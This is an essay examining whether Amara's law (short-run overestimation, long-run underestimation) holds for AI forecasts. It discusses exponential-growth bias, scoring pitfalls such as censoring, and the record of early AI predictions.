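# Short-run and long-run bias in AI forecasts

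## The claim that forecasts run ahead in the short run and behind in the long run

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American researcher who was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California. People repeat it about most new technologies, and very often about artificial intelligence. If it holds for AI, readers could correct forecasts by expecting less than predicted in the next year and more than predicted in the next decade. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to check whether that would have worked.

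### Where the saying comes from

Nobody seems to know where Amara first published the sentence. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026), a blog post, dates it to 1978 but names no publication. The fullest account comes from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984 and whose recollections the science writer Matt Ridley includes in a footnote to *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo recalled that Amara had voiced the idea long before 1984, and guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Amara felt uneasy that others had named the law after him, since he thought the observation obvious. Saffo credited him with stating it crisply and tying it to business forecasting, and traced vaguer versions back to the early 1900s.

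At least one similar saying predates 1978. In a 1965 book that Futility Closet also quotes, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called it "a modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Bill Gates made the same contrast between two years and ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023).

The variants specify numbers of years, and those numbers conflict. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation's first ten years, too little of its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. A ten-year forecast should therefore be too low if Gates is right and too high if Ridley is. Amara's own wording gives no numbers, so a defender can fit it to almost any pair of errors after the fact.

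People apply Amara's law to AI partly because of the field's history. Researchers had rudimentary neural networks in the 1960s, and Ridley describes how most of the people who rushed to found great enterprises were disappointed, in a slump known as an "AI winter", before deep learning revived their hopes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put Amara's law first among seven common errors in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Heise's *Nobel Prize winner* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the SXSW London festival that AI was overrated for the moment, but that in about ten years it would have changed far more than anyone could yet imagine. The law probably also appeals to speakers because it lets them agree with the sceptics about this year and with the enthusiasts about the next decade.

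### A version that could turn out false

The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. On a scale where higher means more progress, a positive error is an overshoot (the forecaster expected more progress, or expected it sooner, than what happened) and a negative error is an undershoot. The horizon, h, is the time between making a forecast and the date or event it is about, and E(h) is the average signed error of forecasts at that horizon. Amara's law then amounts to the claim that E(h) is positive when h is small and negative when h is large, crossing zero somewhere in between.

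People often support this claim with evidence for a weaker one, such as the well-supported claim that forecasts get worse with distance. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) cites a finding by Mullins that short-term technology forecasts generally do better than long-term ones. Fye and coworkers checked forecasts that each named a year for some technological event. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports their results as 38–39% successful at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at eleven years or more. But a 14% success rate doesn't show whether the events came later than forecast, earlier, or some of each. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) doesn't show the direction of the errors either, because it plots the mean squared error of trend forecasts against horizon, and errors of −3 and +3 both square to 9.

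Amara's law is also easy to confuse with the claim that forecasters underestimate progress at every horizon. A forecaster who was too cautious about next year and much too cautious about the next decade fits the second half of Amara's law but contradicts the first. That forecaster should raise every forecast, including next year's, whereas someone applying Amara's law would lower next year's forecast and make it less accurate.

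Amara's law is also confused with the hype cycle, the consulting firm Gartner's picture of expectations that rise sharply, collapse and then recover. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) treats the two as the same. They are related, but the hype cycle describes how expectations change as a technology ages, while Amara's law compares near and far forecasts, which one person can make at the same time. One of Ridley's own examples shows the difference. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. That forecast was too low at a horizon of seven years, but Ridley's explanation, the sour mood that follows early hype, does not depend on the length of the horizon.

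### What counts as an overshoot

Forecasts come in three forms, and the sign needs a slightly different reading in each.

- A date: "a machine will do this in 2030". If the machine does it in 2033, the forecast overshot by three years; if in 2028, it undershot by two. Once 2030 has gone by without the event, the overshoot is certain but its size is not, which is one of the scoring troubles that the next section deals with.
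- A value on a date: "the best model will score 60% on this test at the end of 2027". An actual score of 45% makes this an overshoot of 15 points. For quantities where lower is better, such as an error rate or a price, the signs swap.
- A probability by a date: "there is a 70% chance that a model does this by the end of 2027". A single forecast of this form says little about bias, because every probability short of 0 or 100% lands on one side of the outcome or the other. A group of them says more. If someone gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, there is no bias on average; if five happen, the group overshot by 20 percentage points. This works only where "yes" means more progress, so a question such as "will the record still stand?" has to have its sign flipped.

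Here, short means up to two years, medium means more than two and up to nine, and long means ten or more. These conventions follow Gates's two and ten years and leave a wide middle range in which the sign of the bias could change, so no one has to specify exactly when it does. Other cutoffs are defensible. Fye and coworkers used five and ten years, and under Licklider's maxim five years already counts as long.

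### Capability and deployment

It also matters whether a forecast is about capability or deployment. A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, and a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models) or a demonstration usually settles it. A deployment forecast is about how widely people will use AI, how much of it companies will sell, or how much it will affect the economy. Amara's sentence is about a technology's effect, so it was originally a claim about deployment. Applying it to benchmark scores extends the claim, and the extended version could be false even if the original is true.

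Economists now argue about AI in these terms. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, and that even this would be massive. The Stanford economist Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), compares the economy to a chain. Its weak links are the tasks that people still do and are only slowly getting faster at, and these limit total output however fast the other tasks speed up. Jones thinks the effect could still be profound over several decades, as these constraints ease. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet, which it considers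 "normal" technologies even though they transformed the economy.

Nobody can score any of these forecasts yet, but they show that a person can, without contradiction, expect a great deal of capability and only modest deployment at the same date. If someone pools the two kinds of forecast, a real overshoot in one and a real undershoot in the other may therefore cancel out. And if the near forecasts in a pool are mostly about sales and the far ones mostly about benchmarks, the pooled error could change sign between near and far forecasts even though horizon isn't the cause.

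### Exponential growth and the straight line

The most popular explanation for the pattern is that people are bad at estimating exponential growth. The economists Stango and Zinman define exponential-growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition that *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* adopts. Psychologists have documented the bias since the 1970s, even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Knowing about it does not seem to help much. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which 83% or 91% of subjects, depending on how the question expressed the growth rate, believed that other people would underestimate the number of cases. The subjects then showed the bias themselves.

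Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found a pattern that looks very like Amara's law. In March 2020 they asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Because the guesses were about days already past, they show how people picture a curve, not how well they forecast. In a further experiment, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later, which would be five doublings, or 32 times the current number. People who worked through the period in three-day steps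 gave final estimates 173% higher than those of people who guessed the end point in one go.

Suppose use of a technology doubles every year from a starting level of 1, reaching 2^t after t years. One forecaster expects use to grow by 5 units a year and predicts 1 + 5t. A more cautious forecaster expects it to grow by half a unit a year.

| Years ahead | Actual use | Forecast, 5 units a year | Signed error | Forecast, half a unit a year | Signed error |
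|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | +4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | +7 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | +8 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 | −6 | 3.5 | −28.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 41 | −215 | 5 | −251 |

The forecaster who expects 5 units a year errs as Amara's law describes, overestimating use for about the first 4.6 years and underestimating it afterward. The same pattern appears in the forecaster's dates. Use reaches 11 around year three and a half, later than the forecast of year two, but it reaches 41 in the middle of year six, earlier than the forecast of year eight.

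The cautious forecaster makes the same mistake about the shape of the curve but never overshoots, because their line is too shallow. The true curve initially rises at ln 2 (about 0.69) units a year, and a straight line has to be steeper than that to run ahead of it even briefly. Steeper lines stay ahead for longer, and one that rises 20 units a year is overtaken after about 7.2 years. So the forecaster's initial excitement determines whether the forecast error changes sign, and when.

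Use rose from 0.5 to 1 in the year before the forecast, so a person who extends that gain in a straight line will expect half a unit a year and will undershoot at every horizon. Exponential-growth bias, the popular explanation for Amara's law, can therefore account for underestimates in the long run, but the overestimates in the short run need a separate explanation.

Some errors about growth don't produce a crossing. A forecaster who knows that use is doubling, but thinks it doubles every six months, will overshoot at all horizons by an ever larger margin. The long-run undershoot also persists only if the growth continues. *Intuition and exponential growth* lists the adoption of new technologies among the processes that exponential models can describe, but only for some periods. If use in the example stopped growing permanently at 64, in year six, the line of 5 units a year would catch up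 between years twelve and thirteen and overshoot from then on.

### Where the early overshoot might come from

One possible explanation is the planning fallacy, which *Backward planning* traces to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky and describes as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found the effect for a variety of academic and everyday tasks. They found that participants made predictions by thinking through their plan, paid little attention to past experience, and underestimated their own completion times but not those of others. If that carries over to AI, we would expect company leaders to announce dates for their own products that are too early, and outsiders judging the same products to make this error less or not at all.

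The planning fallacy may not carry over to AI forecasts. The tasks in studies of it are very different from a research programme that takes ten years and thousands of people. Even for ordinary tasks, *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers do not agree on whether people generally underestimate or overestimate the time they need. The planning fallacy also does not explain why forecasts would run behind in the long run, because on its own it would make people's forecasts for their own projects too early at any distance.

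The other possible explanation is hype followed by slow diffusion. The evidence for this is historical rather than experimental. According to Ridley, inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and motors by 1885, but electricity did not begin to transform factories until the early decades of the twentieth century. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* explains that the gains depended on redesigning the factories as well as powering them differently. It also cites evidence that productivity in manufacturing firms follows a J-shape after they adopt a new technology, falling at first while they adjust and rising later for those that survive. Anyone who expected steady gains from the start would be too optimistic about the early gains and could well be too pessimistic about the later ones.

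In *Amara's Law* (Digitopoly, 2026), the economist Shane Greenstein traces both halves of the law to the habit of looking at the technology and not at the economy it has to enter. Engineers expect results too soon because they overlook procurement rules, compatibility checks, retraining and the routines of people who already manage without the product. They underestimate the long-run effects because they also overlook what happens once thousands of firms get past those obstacles and build on one another's discoveries. Greenstein's main example is digital music. MP3 compression had solved the technical problem, but there were no licences or workable payment models, and during the years of lawsuits over the file-sharing service Napster a reasonable observer could have concluded that digital music was overblown. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how people make, sell and hear music.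 Greenstein expects language models to follow the same course, with the large effects coming from firms that reorganise around them.

This explanation best accounts for the change of sign, since it gives a cause for both the short-run overestimate and the long-run underestimate. However, the standard examples are all technologies that succeeded. A product that failed would show an early overestimate with no later underestimate, and writers on Amara's law seldom mention one. The explanation also applies only to deployment. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), Brooks described the pattern as a tendency to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof-of-concept demonstration. On that account, the delay begins after the demonstration, so slow procurement and old factory layouts give no reason to expect that forecasts of the demonstration itself, or of a benchmark score, will be too early.

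## How the choice of scoring method can create or hide a horizon effect

Depending on how a scorer measures error and which forecasts they count, unbiased forecasts can appear to follow Amara's law, and heavily biased forecasts can still get a respectable score.

### Why accuracy scores cannot show bias

Forecasting sites and tournaments often grade people by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Others use the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With both scores, people get the best expected result by stating what they believe. But like the mean squared error, neither shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. For example, the Brier score is 0.49 both for a 70% chance of a breakthrough that doesn't happen and for a 30%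 chance of one that does.

Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed 47,548 predictions on all sorts of topics from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record and judge their own forecasts. The average Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. Yet people overestimated how often the events would happen, and this bias seemed to grow with the time horizon. The scores improved mostly because the long-range predictions had more extreme probabilities. Dillon calculated what the same probabilities would have scored if perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of the events given a 20% chance happened. That score also fell, from 0.138 to 0.118, nearly as much as the actual score.

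The mix of questions can also create a horizon effect. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. If the distant questions in a set are mostly about rare events, scores will improve with horizon even if forecasters know nothing beyond the base rates.

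### Measures that keep the direction

For forecasts of a date, a simple measure is the log ratio of the forecast wait to the actual wait. In base 2, +1 means that the event took half as long as forecast (an undershoot), and −1 means that it took twice as long (an overshoot), so the sign is the reverse of the signed error defined earlier. The ratio makes errors comparable across horizons, because a two-year delay is a large miss on a one-year forecast but a small one on a twenty-year forecast. Scorers should report the median log ratio, not the mean. If waiting times are exponential and the forecaster always gives the true median, the median log ratio is zero but the mean is about +0.3, because a few events arrive almost at once and their ratios are very large.

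The outcome percentile, which suits forecasters who give a whole range of possible values, is the probability they gave to results at or below the actual one. If a forecaster thought there was an 80% chance that the best benchmark score would be 60 or lower, and it was 60, the outcome percentile is 80%. Values above 50% mean an undershoot, once the scorer has flipped the scale for any quantity where lower or earlier means more progress. Over many independent questions, an unbiased and calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A forecaster whose ranges are much too narrow can also average 50%, with percentiles piled up at both ends, so that average alone doesn't establish calibration.

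The third measure compares the number of milestones expected by a fixed date with the number that arrived. As in the earlier example of ten events given 70% each, the scorer adds up the probabilities to get the expected number. Levermore (2023) applied this measure to a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The researchers had expected about nine of 32 milestones by the scoring date, and Levermore judged that ten had arrived. The great advantage of this measure is that it includes milestones that have not arrived.

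### Perfect forecasts that look biased

The other two measures are misleading if the scorer looks only at events that have already happened. For example, forecasters might give the correct median wait for each milestone, meaning the time within which it has an even chance of arriving. If a milestone that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year, the waits follow an exponential distribution, and a milestone with a median wait of m years has a 1 − 2^(−t/m) chance of arriving within t years. After ten years, a scorer lists the milestones that have arrived and compares each with its forecast. The table gives the expected results for 100 milestones at each horizon.

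| Median forecast | Arrived in 10 years | Early | Late | Median wait of those that arrived | Forecast seems too long by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 years | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 75 | 50 | 25 | 3.4 years | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 50 | 50 | 0 | 4.2 years | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 29 | 29 | 0 | 4.6 years | 4.4 |

The forecasts are unbiased but appear to undershoot by more as the horizon grows. After ten years, a milestone with a twenty-year median can only have arrived early or not yet arrived. Statisticians call this loss of information censoring. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, call the resulting error a "surprisingly early bias" because events with a very short observed wait almost by definition came sooner than expected.

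Censoring can make a constant bias look like Amara's law, with forecasts too optimistic in the short run and too pessimistic in the long run. Suppose the true median is 1.5 times the forecast median at every horizon, and only milestones that arrive within the ten years are scored. Of 100 milestones with a one-year forecast, 37 arrive early and 62 late, so the forecasts look too optimistic. Of 100 with a twenty-year forecast, only 21 arrive in that time, all of them early, which makes these forecasts look too pessimistic.

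Comparing expected arrivals with actual ones removes the illusion. Perfect forecasters with a twenty-year median expect 29 arrivals in ten years, and 29 occur. The optimists also expect 29, but only 21 occur, so the method correctly records an overshoot. It also records one at the one-year mark, where the optimists' one-year forecasts imply 50 arrivals and only 37 occur.

Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study lifetimes and machine failures, does the same job by treating each missing milestone as a wait of "more than ten years" instead of discarding it. In the perfect twenty-year case, counting each of the 100 milestones until it arrives or the decade ends gives a total of about 845 years of waiting. Dividing by the 29 arrivals gives roughly one arrival per 29 years of waiting. For an exponential distribution, the median is ln 2 (about 0.69) times that figure, or about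 20 years, as forecast.

Censoring also affects questions with a deadline. If someone asks whether a model will do something before 2040, and a scorer collects all the resolved questions in 2026, that question can be included only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that questions that had resolved early in this way made up at least 3.8% of one dataset and at least 10% of another, both of which others had used to test language models as forecasters. They propose including a question only if the scorer could have verified every possible answer by the time of scoring. Hoga and Lehmann followed the same rule.

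These remedies need forecasts that include probabilities as well as dates. To calculate how many of the twenty-year milestones should have arrived by year ten, the scorer has to know how likely the forecaster thought each one was to arrive by then, and "about 2045" doesn't include that. If the scorer assumes a distribution, the result depends partly on that assumption. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines curves that earlier analysts had fitted to survey answers. One respondent had given a 90% chance that a milestone would arrive within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

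### Sorting forecasts by the date they name

A horizon effect can also appear when no data are missing. Suppose five researchers predict that a milestone will take 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years, and it takes 12. Their average error is zero. But a scorer who sorts the forecasts by horizon will find that the four-year forecast was eight years too early and the twenty-year forecast eight years too late, because sorting by horizon also sorts the researchers by optimism. Any group that disagrees about a date will show this pattern unless the event falls outside the range of their guesses.

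Questions that specify the horizon avoid this problem. If all five researchers give a probability for year four and another for year twenty, each horizon has the same mixture of optimists and pessimists.

Collections of public predictions are especially vulnerable to bias, because nobody set a question and the forecasters were not a random sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates for human-level AI are published more often. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold. Those who expect human-level AI in a decade worry about it more than those who expect it in a century, and publishers probably prefer alarming claims. Negative predictions also tend to go unrecorded. Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation) by 2029. One collection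 recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor.

AI Impacts estimates very roughly that the median predicted date is less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. Surveys are less prone to selection bias because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. Some bias remains, since people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts considers this a likely reason why researchers working on general AI give much earlier dates than other AI researchers.

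Scoring can also change what forecasters say. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people who answer a question such as "will this happen before 2030?" receive reputation points soon after the event if it happens, but only at the deadline if it doesn't. Hoga and Lehmann show that a forecaster who prefers early rewards should therefore overstate the probability. In their simplest model, with the Brier score and two periods, the best answer is (p + er)/(1 + er), where p is the true probability, e is the chance that the event happens in the first period, and r is how much more the forecaster values a reward in the first period than in the second. With p = 50%, e = 20% and r = 0.5, the best answer is 54.5%.

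They then compared the forecasts of 202 Metaculus users on questions that could resolve early with the same users' forecasts on questions with a fixed resolution date, weighting the two sets of questions to cover similar topics. On questions that could resolve early, users gave an average forecast of 79% for events that happened 70% of the time. A mental bias about such events might explain this instead, but forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which is what the reward explanation predicts. Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow as forecasts look further ahead. If so, it would push long-run forecasts towards overestimation, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts.

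### Differences that travel with the horizon

Near and far forecasts usually differ in more than their distance. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no sign of bias in the outcome percentiles of AI questions when all were pooled. But forecasts had been too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. The error in a pooled collection could therefore change sign with distance only because the mix of questions changed, as in the earlier example of sales and benchmarks.

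The forecasters may also differ between horizons. If company leaders make most of the one-year predictions, because they are announcing products, and academics make most of the twenty-year ones, then a comparison of horizons is partly a comparison of professions. The wording of the question also affects forecasts. Adamczewski describes a survey that asked half of the respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability. The answers of those who were given a year consistently implied later dates.

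Differences in when forecasts were made are harder to deal with. Every ten-year forecast that had come due by the end of 2026 was made in 2016 or earlier, while one-year forecasts can come from any year up to 2025. If progress sped up unexpectedly after 2020, the ten-year forecasts that came due recently would all underestimate it. The error would be real, but it might reflect one unusual decade more than a general tendency in how people think about the long run.

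A single breakthrough can also change the outcomes of many questions at once. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set, partly because correlated outcomes give luck too much influence. Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance to each of 50 milestones, and 37 arrive instead of the expected 25. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 3.5, and an excess of 12 is strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 11.6, and the same excess is unremarkable because the 50 questions carry only about as much information as five independent ones.

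Adding questions from the same years doesn't help much when one event can affect many of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast and resolution dates. In their example, the 2024 US presidential election affects many questions about 2025 at once, so it should matter in only one of the periods.

### Scales, ceilings and unclear outcomes

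Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so a forecast of 95% can be 95 points too high but only 5 points too low. Percentage points are also a poor unit near the ends of the scale. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% both double the number of problems solved, but the second is five times as large in points. In log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two rises are similar in size, at 0.71 and 0.81.

The choice of unit can change the apparent effect of horizon. Suppose models start at 2% on a benchmark and gain 1.5 units of log odds a year, while a forecaster expects a gain of 1 unit. In percentage points, the forecast is too low by 3 after one year, 36 after three, 22 after five and 10 after six. The error shrinks in the later years only because scores cannot exceed 100%, but someone who looked at just those years would think the forecaster's bias was shrinking. In log odds, the error grows by half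 a unit each year because the forecaster underestimates the rate of progress by a constant amount. However, log odds have no finite value at 0% or 100%, and faulty questions keep the practical ceiling of some benchmarks below 100%.

Probabilities have the same problem. Adamczewski notes that squared error penalizes a gap of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%. Yet going from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while going from 94% to 99% multiplies them by more than six.

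Sometimes nobody can tell whether a forecast came true. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate "reliable" forecasts had to be. A scorer has to either drop such a forecast or choose a standard after learning the outcome. If old, long-range predictions are vaguer than recent ones, these choices will affect the long-horizon results most, and a scorer who believes in Amara's law could easily make choices that support it.

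A delay in testing models creates a different distortion. Suppose someone forecasts the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, and the strongest model comes out in December but nobody tests it until March. The recorded score will be too low, and the forecast will look like an overshoot. In forecasts of dates, a three-month delay makes a one-year wait look 25% longer but a ten-year wait only 2.5% longer, so the false overshoot is concentrated at short horizons. Results that laboratories keep private have a similar effect, and Levermore thought the count of milestones met was probably too low for this reason.

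Scenarios raise a separate problem, because their writers often describe the single most likely course of events, and the most likely date (the mode) can be much earlier than the median. This is because waiting times have a long tail of late dates. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the median is ten years, the mode is about 5.3 years, and the event has only a 21% chance of arriving by then. A scorer who treated the mode as a median would judge about 79% of unbiased forecasts to be too early. The gap between the mode and the median widens with more uncertainty, which is usual at longer horizons. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and others, 2025) therefore need to be scored against any probabilities their writers gave.

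### Looking for bias in revisions

Researchers can look for bias before any question resolves. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model will pass some test by 2030, but already expects to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might state later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a forecast of 40% meets this condition if it has a one-in-three chance of rising to 60% and a two-in-three chance of falling to 30%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) describes ideal forecasts of a future event as martingales. If forecasters keep raising their probabilities of progress across many questions, their earlier forecasts were probably too low.

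However, one run of revisions is weak evidence. If someone correctly gives a 10% chance that an event will happen within ten years, nine times out of ten it won't happen, and the probability must fall to zero, probably in a long series of small steps. Large moves aren't very rare either. An unbiased forecaster who starts at p has up to a p/q chance of reaching a higher probability q, so a climb from 20% to 60% can happen up to a third of the time.

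Dates are even trickier to score. Suppose the wait for an event is exponentially distributed with a median of twenty years. If a year passes without the event, the median is still twenty years away, so the forecaster has to move the predicted date one year later. This happens with a probability of about 97% each year, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. In the remaining 3% of cases, the event happens and the date moves about two decades earlier. People who point out that a predicted date keeps slipping are looking only at events that have not happened yet, which is another example of censoring.

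A better test pools many questions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that when someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability must on average add up to the uncertainty resolved. For a question that starts at p and ends with a definite answer, that amount is p(1 − p), or 0.25 if p is 50%. A climb from 50% to 100% in five steps of ten points adds up to only 0.05. If most questions looked like that, the forecaster would be reacting too slowly to news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to average the difference between the squared changes and the uncertainty resolved over many questions and sort it by the time left until resolution, which could show whether people react differently at long range. But squared changes, like the Brier score, have no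 sign, so the direction of the revisions needs a separate check.

*Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) shows that a failed test implies little about the forecaster's reasoning. In one example, a person starts at 50% and always ends up at either 80% or 100%. Correct updating can produce this seemingly irrational pattern if the person was wrong about which kinds of evidence were likely to turn up. Someone could therefore reason well and still make forecasts that are too low for years because they misjudged how often AI breakthroughs occur. The cause hardly matters for measuring bias, since the forecasts were too low either way.

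Forecasters have recently moved their dates both earlier and later for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, since an average can shift merely because different people are answering. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. Most of those who revised in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The definitions of AGI varied, and the chart's creator had to estimate some of the ranges. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates over about five years. They think that agreement between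 independent methods strengthens the evidence, but it does so less than it might seem, because all of these methods respond to the same few years of AI progress.

### What a fair test would look like

To test Amara's law on AI directly, researchers would ask the same people to forecast the same quantity at several horizons. Each person might give probabilities for a range of scores on one benchmark after one, three and ten years, and separately for a range of values of some measure of AI use. The researchers would then subtract each person's one-year error from their ten-year error, which cancels any optimism or caution that affects both horizons equally. If Amara's law holds, the remaining difference should show a shift from overestimation to underestimation.

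The ten-year question needs a measure that will still be informative in ten years. Benchmarks saturate (models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them), so the researchers would need a very hard test or an open-ended measure, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. They would write the resolution rules in advance and set money aside to test the leading models when the question resolves.

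Every question would be scored on a fixed date, whether or not the milestone had arrived. This prevents censoring, and it also removes the reward for predicting early arrivals if forecasters get their points only on that date. Hoga and Lehmann consider fixed dates the best option in most areas for their simplicity, although forecasters may care little about a reward many years away.

The researchers would also have to repeat the exercise from several starting years. A single round starting in 2026 would compare progress in 2027 with progress up to 2036, and a surge in the early 2030s could make the ten-year forecasts look too low for reasons that might never recur. Several rounds would also let them compare forecasts made different numbers of years ahead of the same target year, and so score them against the same outcome. Even three non-overlapping rounds would take thirty years. The existing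 record can only approximate this design, most closely where the same group answered the same question about more than one date.

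## Public predictions by researchers, futurists and company leaders

Public predictions about AI date back to the 1950s and make up most of the forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and whose target dates have passed. They overrepresent bold claims, but unlike newer forecasts, they can already be used to test Amara's claim that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects.

### Early claims at long range

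In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four ten-year predictions at a meeting of operations researchers, which they published in 1958 (Simon 1998; passage reprinted in Conversable Economist 2020). They expected that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", as long as the rules let it compete, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The other two predictions were about music and psychology. They based their confidence on the speed of recent research and on what computers could already do, such as design small electric motors for a manufacturer, play a fair game of checkers and, in the case of the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois, compose music.

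The chess prediction was far too early. According to AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks such predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 played well below master level. The best programs reached master level in the early 1980s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was 40 years after the 1957 meeting instead of the predicted ten, a log ratio of −2.

The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but people had posed the problem and few outside the field had heard of it. On a stricter reading of "important", the prediction may have come true only recently. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open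 questions in mathematics, in September 2026. Simon and Newell were therefore 29 to 59 years too early.

Simon went further in a 1965 book on automation, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could do very little of it. Much manual work is still beyond them, so the prediction is now 41 years overdue. Alan Turing had made a longer-range forecast than either of these. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recounts his 1950 estimate that machines would have a 30% pass rate on the Turing test by 2000. No program achieved that in time.

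All of these are overshoots at horizons of ten to fifty years, where Amara's law predicts undershoots. The field's founders also overshot at very short range. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people spend two months working on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues consider the proposal careful and well informed for its time, but still very wrong. They trace the error to the belief that a person who understands a concept informally and can formalise part of it can formalise all of it. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only very skilled people could do, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. If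 that explanation is right, the error doesn't depend on the horizon, because someone who underestimates a problem will predict a solution too early whether they allow a summer or twenty years.

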